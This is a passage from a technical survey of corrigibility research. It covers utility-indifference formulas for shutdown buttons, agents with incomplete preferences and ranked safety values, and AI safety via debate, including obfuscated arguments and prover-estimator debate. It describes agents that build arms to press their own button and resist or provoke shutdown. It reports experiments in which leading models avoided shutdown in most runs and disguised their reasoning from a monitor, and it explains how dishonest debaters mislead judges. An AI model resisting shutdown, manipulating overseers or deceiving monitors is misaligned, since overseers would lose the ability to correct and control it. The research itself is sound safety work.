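If somebody presses the button, the expected value of U is E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁). The two U_S terms cancel and leave E[U_N | no press; a₁], which is also the expected value if nobody presses. The agent's expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press; a₁] whatever the chance of a press, so it will not give up any U_N to change that chance. The agent also shuts down when it should, because at the last step f(a₁) is a constant that a₂ can't affect, and the agent does what is best under U_S.

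### An arm that presses the button

The agent maximises the average of U_N over the worlds in which nobody presses the button. It can raise that average by changing which worlds those are.

Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 under U_N. (Soares and colleagues use a coin toss.) If button presses are independent of the outcome, the average over the worlds without a press is 5, so the agent expects 5. Now suppose the agent builds a mechanical arm that presses the button exactly when the plan fails. The plan then succeeds in every world without a press, so the average over those worlds is 10. If the plan fails, f(a₁) compensates the agent as if it would otherwise have received 10. The agent therefore expects 10 whether or not the plan succeeds, and would give up almost 5 units of utility to build an arm that doesn't make the plan any more likely to succeed.

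The earlier result still holds, since the agent won't sacrifice utility merely to make a press more or less likely. But it will do so to make presses coincide with bad outcomes. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to doing damage whenever its plans go badly, so that the programmers shut it down then. If it expects them to press the button after something it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to persuade them not to. The formula therefore fails both the criterion against causing a press and the criterion against preventing one.

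Soares and colleagues compared this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's complaint about a theory of choice that recommends whichever action would be the best news to learn about. They suggested that the agent might instead reason about what would happen if nobody pressed the button, regardless of how presses and outcomes are usually connected, but left this to future work.

One repair, which later researchers found again, is to set the agent's compensation to whatever it expects from normal operation at the moment the button is pressed. By the time the arm presses the button, the plan has already failed, so the compensation is 0. Averaged over success and failure, the agent expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as without the arm. Since building the arm loses some utility, the agent is better off not building it.

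The repair also needs a random device. If the arm never misses, there are no worlds in which the plan fails and nobody presses the button, so the average over those worlds is zero divided by zero. Armstrong noticed this difficulty in 2010, and it is one reason he wanted a random event. In Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, the device sits between the button and the agent. It almost always lets the signal through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. In a few worlds, then, the plan fails, the arm presses, and the agent carries on anyway. The agent gets 0 in those worlds, which is the right compensation.

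The three-step model doesn't allow this repair, because the agent learns the outcome of the plan and the state of the button in a single observation, and f depends only on what the agent did before that. In a footnote, Soares and colleagues mention that a longer model would need separate compensation for every partial history, but set this aside as a technicality. The coin example thus refutes compensation that the designers fix at the first action, but not compensation that the agent recalculates as it learns more. Readers have since disagreed about how much the paper rules out.

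### Successors and the button itself

The other main flaw in the 2015 formula concerns what the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a construction site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but doing so would take a little extra work.

Suppose that skipping the work raises the value of normal operation from 10 to 10.1 and lowers the value of a shutdown under U_S from 0 to −1,000, because the machines would keep going. If the agent does the work, the compensation f is 10 − 0 = 10, and its total if somebody presses the button is 0 + 10 = 10. If it skips the work, f is 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, and its total is −1,000 + 1,010.1 = 10.1. The agent gains 0.1 by leaving out the stop command. It would gain the same amount however much damage the machines might cause, because f always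 covers the loss.

Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep its own button working. Armstrong wrote in 2015 that the agent might dismantle the button if it needed the materials, and that designers would have to combine indifference with other measures. He also thought that a small change might solve the problem of disobedient sub-agents. According to *Corrigibility*, however, his version of the method already avoids the machinery problem but makes the agent take bad gambles.

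Part of the difficulty is that the criteria conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button will not devote any resources to obedient machines unless U_N happens to reward them. Soares and colleagues pointed out this conflict but could not say how much an agent should devote to them. An agent required to do whatever it takes might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

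### Later versions of indifference

Armstrong's 2015 paper generalises the method to any change of goal. The agent is maximising a utility function u when it receives a signal to switch to another, v. At that moment its total becomes

v − E(v | the signal gets through) + E(u | the device blocks the signal) + C,

where C collects the constants from earlier switches. Armstrong proved that the agent behaves as a pure u-maximiser before the switch and a pure v-maximiser after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. If v rewards shutdown, this meets all the criteria except the one about successors. The proof assumes that the agent can produce only a bounded amount of utility. It also takes the agent's expectations as given, although an agent that could tamper with its own estimates might be able to award itself more compensation.

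Arbital's overview page *Utility indifference*, which shares its title with Armstrong's first report, goes through several alternatives and the flaw in each. In one, the agent gives U_N and U_S fixed weights of 75% and 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. Its calculations give a press a 25% chance, so an impact now appears to have a 25% chance too. The same trick seems to give a lottery ticket a 75% chance of winning.

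Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a more careful rule. In its simpler form, the agent looks for an action that is best given the chance of a button press that the action itself produces. In the asteroid example, there may be no such action, because each time the agent recalculates the chance, a different action looks best. They then proposed that the agent treat the button's state as if it had been set by something outside the world, rather than by the events that normally cause a press. In the arm example, this also brings the agent's expectation back to 5. According to Arbital, researchers suspected that such an agent might misbehave because it could assign almost no probability to the world it is in.

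Armstrong and Laurent Orseau also studied a simpler agent in 2016, which learns by trial and error and can neither modify itself nor anticipate a shutdown. They called an agent interruptible if people can repeatedly force it to do nothing without teaching it to avoid the interruption. Q-learning, a standard method, has this property because it estimates the value of a situation by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, so an interruption doesn't change the estimate. A related method, Sarsa, learns from what the agent actually did next, so it may learn to avoid places where interruptions happen, but a small change fixes this. The result concerns only the incentive to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Arbital points out that it depends on a kind of blindness in these learners that a more general AI system probably wouldn't share.

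*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent that understands much more and can reason about preserving its own utility function. Holtman proved that the layer removes the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. Unlike Armstrong's agents, his also have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the safety features, and Holtman left open how an agent should behave after a successful attack. He developed the proofs alongside a simulator that let him watch the agents' behaviour.

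### Indifference and bets

Any agent that is fully indifferent to shutdown has to give up something else. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, proves this from two conditions that both sound reasonable:

- Betting condition: if two actions lead to the same chance of a shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- Indifference condition: if one action is better than another given a shutdown, and also better given no shutdown, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the chance of a shutdown.

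The post's example is a war between two countries, which a commenter translated into a story about shutdown. The agent in that story can behave alarmingly, which makes a shutdown 90% likely, or reassuringly, which makes it 10% likely. It also bets on whether the shutdown will happen. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays 0, minus a fee of 0.1 for betting on the more likely result.

| Behaviour and bet | Utility if no shutdown | Utility if shutdown | Expected utility |
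|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, bets on no shutdown | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Alarming, bets on shutdown | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reassuring, bets on shutdown | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reassuring, bets on no shutdown | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

An agent that behaves alarmingly and bets on no shutdown should bet on a shutdown instead, by the betting condition, because that raises its expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8. The indifference condition then requires it to behave reassuringly and keep the same bet, because that is 0.1 better whether or not the shutdown happens. Reassuring behaviour makes a shutdown unlikely, so the betting condition requires it to bet on no shutdown. But with that bet, alarming behaviour is 0.1 better in both cases, so the agent returns to where it started. No agent can meet both conditions in every situation without cycling like this. The post extends the result to every utility function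 that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

The 2015 formula violates the betting condition. An agent that uses it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when somebody will almost certainly press it. Armstrong's 2015 agent would do much the same, since it plans as if the random device will block the signal.

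One commenter argued that a corrigible agent should sometimes break the betting condition. Suppose an agent wants to improve human intelligence. It could run careful studies together with people, or release a virus that makes people cleverer but unwilling ever to shut the agent down. If the chance of a shutdown is close to zero either way, an agent that meets the betting condition would prefer the virus, because it gets results sooner. The post concludes that designers should look for agents that break one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways.

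### Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. It concerns an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

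The theorem applies only if the agent has a preference between the two. In 2025 Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, meaning the time until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers five minutes with three coins to five minutes with one coin, but has no preference between either of these and two minutes with one coin. No ordinary utility function can represent this, because the two-minute history would need the same utility as both five-minute histories, which must have different utilities. Such preferences are called incomplete.

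An agent with no preference between running for two different lengths of time before shutdown chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that it won't give anything up to shift probability from one length to another, so it won't give anything up to resist or hasten shutdown either. It also breaks the betting condition, because it ignores how likely each length is when it weighs a plan.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds by reducing the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. They measured neutrality as −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), summed over the possible lengths l, which is highest when all lengths are equally likely. They measured usefulness as the number of coins the agent collected divided by the most it could have collected in a history of that length, averaged over lengths. The trained agents scored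 close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that an agent can have perfect usefulness and still do badly. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short history and a hundred in a long one. If it picks a length at random with equal probability and then collects every coin it can, it averages 50.5 coins, whereas an ordinary agent would extend the history and collect a hundred. The gap grows with the value of the longer history, so the agent seriously compromises on maximising U_N. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not what people usually mean by usefulness.

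Thornley's agents thus meet the criteria against causing and preventing a press, if training produces the preferences he describes. His own requirements also include shutting down when somebody presses the button, but they don't cover successors. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, doubts that the proposal ensures even the other criteria, because such an agent may treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

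### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's own design is the closest of the newer ones to Armstrong's idea of compensation. It applies to any change of goal, including shutdown. First, the designer lets the agent refuse any change without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent requests. Then the designer gives it a new reward for each action, equal to what the action would be worth under the original goal *if the agent refused*, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward.

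Hudson gives the example of an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the requests. Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to its target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusals, it detours to press the button, and if she rewards it for accepting, it loops back to get more requests. With the new reward, it goes straight to the target and accepts any request.

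The same reward removes the incentive to build the mechanical arm. If the agent refuses to shut down, the plan is worth 5 on average with or without the arm. But the reward doesn't remove the bad gambles, because the agent values a bet against being shut down as if it had refused, so the bet always appears to win.

Hudson proved that the design is corrigible and does not reduce performance, and says that it meets every criterion on the 2015 list except the one about successors, for which there is an extension. The proof assumes that every other way of blocking a request has at least some downside for the agent, that the same action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has, and that the original goal doesn't place a value on its own survival. The design produced the intended behaviour in grid-world experiments. Describing the goal in a prompt also made language models much less likely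 to disguise their written reasoning to escape a monitor that could shut them down.

### Nayebi's ranked values

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts with another impossibility result. No single reward function leads an agent to meet all five criteria in every environment that contains an off action, an action that lets the agent overwrite its own reward, and some disasters that the reward scores as positive.

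Nayebi replaces the single reward with five scores. In order of priority, they measure whether the agent defers to the human, keeps the off-switch accessible to the human, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and does its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, and the weights differ so much that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety.

He proved his first guarantee for a one-round game. The assistant has an action in mind and can take it, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve the action or shut the assistant down. The first score is +1 for waiting and −1 for anything else. Every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages, and then does as well as it can on the task. This meets all the criteria except the one about successors, which don't exist in a one-round game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes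 that the result doesn't require the assistant to be uncertain about what people want. But the assistant needs approval for everything it does, and the game has no action for overwriting the reward, as the impossibility result did.

A longer version of the game lets the assistant create other agents. They inherit the five scores exactly, so the game meets the criterion about successors by construction. Nayebi also allows for errors in learning the scores and in planning, and bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies, or does something irreversible.

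The assumptions of this second theorem are very restrictive. Nayebi writes γ for the discount factor, which is how much the next round counts compared with the present one, and α₁ to α₅ for the weights. The theorem requires three safety margins that are each larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is at least the sum of the first four weights. Since α₄ is the smallest of those four, B is larger than 4α₄. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, so the requirement can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. This excludes any agent that plans far ahead.

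Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever break these rules. However, checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Was it a dead end?

The 2015 formula, with compensation fixed at the first action, is a dead end because it fails in both the arm and construction site examples. Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S in that form could meet their criteria.

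The wider family of utility indifference methods is not a dead end. Compensation that depends on what the agent knows when the button is pressed still works in the arm example, and Holtman and Hudson have continued to develop versions of it. The flaw with successors has been harder to fix. Armstrong's versions leave it open, and Holtman, Hudson and Nayebi deal with it only by adding mechanisms or assumptions. The impossibility proof doesn't rule out the family either, because an agent may violate the betting condition and still be safe. But the proof does mean that anyone who proposes a fully indifferent agent needs to explain which bad bets it will take.

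A commenter on Arbital's page objected to the whole approach, arguing that the reason to study corrigibility was the hope of building an agent with some intellectual humility, and that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) comes closer to that hope. Its robot is uncertain about what the human wants, so a human's attempt to switch it off is evidence that its plan is bad. Soares and colleagues had already criticised this kind of solution, using the example of an agent that aims for whatever gives people internal satisfaction and has to learn what that is. It might conclude that drugs work best, and would then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. A robot that truly aims at what the human wants avoids this, but Hudson points out that building one is itself an unsolved problem. *The Oversight Game* adds that even such a robot may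 resist shutdown if it has information that the human lacks.

### From the model to trained systems

A proof that a formula fails applies to any agent that maximises it, however the agent was made and however intelligent it is. We can know that the agent in the mechanical arm example has a reason to build the arm without building the agent. But a trained neural network doesn't contain U_N or f(a₁) as written. If a developer rewarded it according to the formula, it might never discover the trick with the arm, or it might learn some other behaviour that scored equally well in training. She can learn from the proof that the reward leaves an incentive for manipulation, but she would have to run experiments to find out whether training produces an agent that acts on it.

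Thorstad makes a related point about theorems that predict resistance to shutdown. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares about the results of interfering with its shutdown button but not about the interference itself. An agent that cares about people's wishes may well violate this assumption after somebody has asked it to stop. The request also gives it information, since people rarely ask without a reason. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something off the pavement but may still drop it when told to.

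Thorstad also examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that agents are very likely to avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training. Under this assumption, training does not constrain the reward function in situations outside the training data. But real systems generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. The theorem is valid, but the assumption is probably false of current systems.

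The same caution applies to the encouraging proofs. Nayebi's guarantees depend on accurate scores for deference, truthfulness and the rest, which the developer has to learn from data. He describes this as the remaining challenge and considers it an ordinary machine-learning problem. But learning those scores may be most of the difficulty for an agent that works for hours with many tools.

Developers can also test trained systems directly. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user asked them to allow it, the figure fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority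 over everything else reduced its figure to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining to three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the behaviour.

These results depend heavily on the wording of the instructions, which the three-step model leaves out. *ShutdownMod* (2026) introduces a broader test, which inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's earlier work and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. One reason agents gave for carrying on was that they put the task first. A U_N-maximiser would have the same reason, though the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its behaviour.

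## Human experiments and complexity theory: obfuscated arguments in debate

The proofs about utility indifference involve no people, because a few formulas can describe the agent and its shutdown button. Debate relies on a human judge, so its success depends partly on which arguments people can follow.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in their 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*. In their version, two copies of the same AI system debate, and a human judge's verdict serves as their reward in training. Beth Barnes, who later tested the idea, explained it to Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, using the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One copy suggests a place, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that a faster passport costs less than the extra fare to the alternative destination,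 so the judge only has to check a price.

The argument for an answer forms a tree, in which the answer rests on a few claims, those rest on smaller claims, and the smallest are simple enough for the judge to check. If every claim rests on two others, a tree twenty levels deep ends in about a million small claims. If the answer is false, at least one of these is also false, and an opponent who knows which branch it is on can lead the judge to it in twenty moves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

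Perfect play requires unlimited computing power. With real debaters, debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that the 2018 paper already treats this as an assumption, which may not hold in every setting.

### Physics questions and crowd workers

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played every role. The debaters were members of the research team and its contractors, and they knew a fair amount of physics. One argued for the correct answer to a physics problem and the other for a wrong one. A typical problem was to work out what happens to the water level when floating icebergs containing different things melt, which people often get wrong.

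The judges were crowd workers. The first ones paid little attention or reasoned poorly, so the researchers added a screening test. To qualify, a worker had to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem *wrong*. The second condition kept a gap in knowledge between judges and debaters, which debate is supposed to bridge. Another participant, who knew no more physics than a judge, explained the wording of the problems so that the debates didn't turn into arguments about definitions.

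Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team had people play to win, looked at how the dishonest debater won, changed the rules and played again. The process resembles the builder and breaker method in the ELK report, except that the breaker had to beat a live opponent.

### Rules that closed loopholes

Most of the weaknesses they found had a remedy.

| Weakness | Rule change |
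|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodges questions and steers away from weak points | Debaters list their claims and objections, and the debate continues on a single claim and the objection to it |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | The opponent can make the debate about whether the claims support the answer |
| An ambiguous word changes its meaning halfway through | Cross-examination of a saved copy |
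| A debater keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never ends | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Exaggerated confidence usually wins | Debaters maximise a score for accurate probabilities instead of their number of wins |
| Two claims are each plausible but can't both be true | Each probability takes the same debater's earlier claims as given |

The iceberg problem led to the cross-examination rule. A dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus the air bubble inside it in another, and a judge who saw only one part could not notice the switch. With cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate has moved to, so it can't pick the convenient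 meaning. It must either stick to one meaning or answer at random and contradict itself when the opponent asks again. Because people can't be copied, the human debaters played in teams, and a teammate who had read the debate only up to the original statement answered for them.

The penalty for choosing which part of the argument to examine next works because only an honest debater can expect to recover it. A debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is loses a few points at each level and regains them all on reaching the mistake. A debater who attacks a sound argument has no mistake to reach, so the points stay lost.

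The change in scoring deals with a subtler trick, exaggerated confidence. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. In the 98 cases out of 100 where the claim is true, the dishonest debater looks slightly better, so training that rewards wins also rewards exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome gives for one over the other, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave that outcome. The exaggerator then gains ln(0.9999/0.98), about 0.02, in each of those 98 cases and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), about 5.3, in each of the other two. On average it loses about 0.09 per claim.

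### One false step among a hundred

No rule change fixed the last weakness. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false answer with a 100-step argument that works only if every step is true. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater has other reasons to know the answer is wrong, so he knows the argument has a flaw, but each step looks 99% likely to him. If he may challenge one step, he finds the error 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge checks a true step and the dishonest debater wins.

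Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They found that a dishonest debater could often build one with a simple procedure. He picks a subclaim that would probably be true if his answer were right and is about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be usable as support for the answer. He then argues for the subclaim in the same way, and repeats the process. Eventually he is either defending something true or has collected enough useful false assumptions to prove anything.

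They also give a version in formal logic, where a statement "X implies Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false. Let F be the false answer, and let A, B and C be three unrelated statements, each 50% likely. The debater claims A, and also that A implies F. To support A he claims that B implies A, and that (B implies A) implies A. To support "A implies F" he uses C in the same way. Exactly one of the four resulting steps is false:

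| A | Other statement | False step |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| True | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |

Anyone who can't tell whether A, B and C are true has to give each of the four steps a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of steps. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, and although one is certainly false, each is more than 99% likely to be true.

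The other illustration is RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests show that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors, and offers a test result with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false. But a debater who could always tell which one could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the range it might lie in, which would take about 1,024 rounds. So the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

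Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, since an honest debater could explain to the judge that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring. They worried more about the physics arguments, because those have no such recognizable structure. They looked at several of the dishonest trees and found no way to locate the flaw without reading every node.

### Why a judge can't just distrust long arguments

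A judge who rejected every long argument would never fall for an obfuscated one, but she would also reject many true answers. Suppose all 100 steps are true, and a dishonest critic replies that there must be a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it. The judge sees what she saw with the obfuscated argument: a long argument, one debater who trusts it, one who doesn't, and a step that proves correct when she checks it. If she started out thinking that a sound argument and an argument with one flaw were equally likely, checking one correct step raises her confidence from 50% to about 50.3%. After checking 90 correct steps, she would still be only 91% sure.

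Honest arguments in the physics debates were long. In two of them, less than half of the argument took about 30 nodes. Honest and dishonest debaters sometimes disagreed about a final claim by as little as 100% versus 96%, so a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the right one. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect. In an argument of 100 independent steps, a judge who is 99% sure of each should be only 37% sure of the conclusion.

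Asking whether a debater reached its belief by the argument it gives may not help a judge, because honest debaters also argue in ways that differ from their own thinking when an expert's shortcuts would mean nothing to a layperson. A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater open a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had also considered this, but worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion are often of the kind "this approach usually gets messy", which the expert learned from many examples and can't justify step by step. Barnes told Filan that she might notice something suspicious in an argument about mechanics, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

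Theorists already knew that perfect play could require impossible amounts of computation, and Irving had raised the general problem years earlier. The human debates showed that a dishonest debater can cause this problem deliberately, in ordinary language and on ordinary questions. The evidence for this is informal, and Barnes said in the interview that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written several obfuscated arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could produce more. They did not systematically ask other experts to find the flaws.

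Even so, they lowered their expectations considerably. With cross-examination and debaters who had unlimited computing power, the theory covered answers whose proofs are exponentially long. They concluded that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power, which is the complexity class MA.

### Writing out the whole argument

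Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accepted that limit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and worked out what debate can guarantee within it. Their basic protocol has three steps:

1. One debater writes out its entire reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. The other debater points to a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, and the verdict on it decides the debate.

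An honest critic can handle the 100-step argument here by going through all 100 steps and predicting what a person would say about each. In this setting, the honest debater provably needs only a little more computation than it would take to answer the question, even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The number of human judgements also stays fixed, however long the argument is. For a contract written by an AI system, a human rater would look at the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The result also extends to human judges who don't always give the same answer, and that theorem has been formalised in the proof checker Lean.

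The difficulty is that somebody has to write out the whole argument, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) explains why this may be infeasible for the most interesting questions. An AI system may use shortcuts that it learned from an enormous amount of training data, and a version of its argument that people can follow may be far longer. If the number of steps is squared, a million steps become a trillion.

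Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that the obvious remedy, going back to the tree, fails even with two levels. In this approach, the debater writes the short version in its own terms and expands only the step the critic picks. Some steps may be questions to which neither debater knows the answer, and a liar can assert answers to all of them. For example, he can divide the range of possible factors of a number like RSA-2048 into many intervals and claim separately that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the critic would have to search every interval to find one.

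### Planted questions

Brown-Cohen and Irving then considered a repair in which the critic chooses two primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a copy of the dishonest debater that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims to know which intervals contain factors, the critic, who chose the primes, can show that it is wrong. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, it can hardly claim to know the answer in the original case.

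This works only if the critic can produce questions with a hidden answer that look just like the real ones. The analysis includes a case where he can't. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a string so that the only way to find an input for a chosen output is trial and error. In one kind of puzzle, used by some digital currencies, the player is given a string and must find a second one so that the hash of the two meets a fixed target. Checking a solution is easy, but even the person who sets the puzzle can't make up a solved example. If the target can vary, he can make one by picking a solution, hashing it, and announcing the result as the target.

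They also tried restricting the kinds of question that may come up. One rule would have required debaters to handle the opposite of every question they can handle. This demanded too much, because the opposite of an easy question can be hard. A computer can easily check whether a network has a route shorter than a certain length, but checking whether it has a route longer than that, without repeating a stop, is famously hard.

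A reader also objected that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know" to every planted question, even if the original debater knew the answer. One author replied that he and his coauthors would need some guarantee that the planted and real questions are about equally hard, and that he did not know how to state one. He added that they had found a different protocol with better properties.

### Prover–estimator debate, step by step

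That protocol appeared in 2025. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the critic to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, gives probabilities. The version of July 2026 goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer.
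2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, with a rule for working out the claim from them.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A random draw picks one of those combinations, and the rule turns it into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it earns the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and "about right" earns nothing. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.
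6. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 start again with it. The rewards grow by a fixed factor, ρ, in every round.
7. In the last round a human judge decides the claim, and that verdict replaces the random draw in the reward. The evidence that the judge looks at comes from a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate, which forces the prover to tell a single consistent story, much as cross-examination does.

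In the earlier example of a false answer with 100 steps, the estimator can give the answer no chance of being true and say that exactly one step is false, with each step equally likely to be the false one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the check in step 5. If it picks a step and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages out to zero. The false answer therefore earns the prover nothing, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

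Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer can't supply convincing tests, the reviewer doesn't approve the code.

### What the theorem guarantees

A drawback is that some true arguments fail too. Suppose the answer is correct and all 100 steps are true, but the *estimator* is dishonest and gives the same probabilities as before. The honest prover picks a step, says that 99% is too low, and gains 0.01. With ρ = 4 and a single breakdown into steps, the prover would have earned the opening reward of 1/4², or 0.0625, from an honest estimator, so the estimator gains by lying.

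The paper excludes such cases by requiring the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. An argument in which all 100 steps must hold has ρ = 100. In the paper's contrasting example, two thirds of the published studies find a drug effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to destroy the majority, so ρ is 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand.

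Their main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of levels of subclaims and V the prover's average total reward.

- If the argument is ρ-stable and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in it, an honest prover gets V ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds it to V ≤ P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin of error.

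A prover that is right 60% of the time therefore earns at most about 60% of an honest prover's reward. The paper concludes that if the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering nearly every question correctly. Stability is needed only to guarantee that a correct prover can win. A prover with no stable argument loses even when it is right, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good answers.

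The second half also gives the computation the estimator needs. The estimator's size grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question, and it may use the prover's abilities at every step. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, so q has to stay small and a long argument needs many levels. But the honest reward shrinks with each level, and η has to be smaller than that reward. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the reward is 1/4,096, which makes 1/η² larger than 16 million. The paper calls this effort comparable to the prover's, which is true in the sense that it doesn't explode with the length of the question.

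The theorem shows that a good estimator exists but not how to get one. The proof starts from an estimator that treats all combinations as equally likely. Whenever the prover is able to tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, the proof corrects them slightly, and only a limited number of corrections are needed. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The authors hope that ordinary training will find a similar estimator.

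The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and fixed it in the 2026 version.

### An objection to the title

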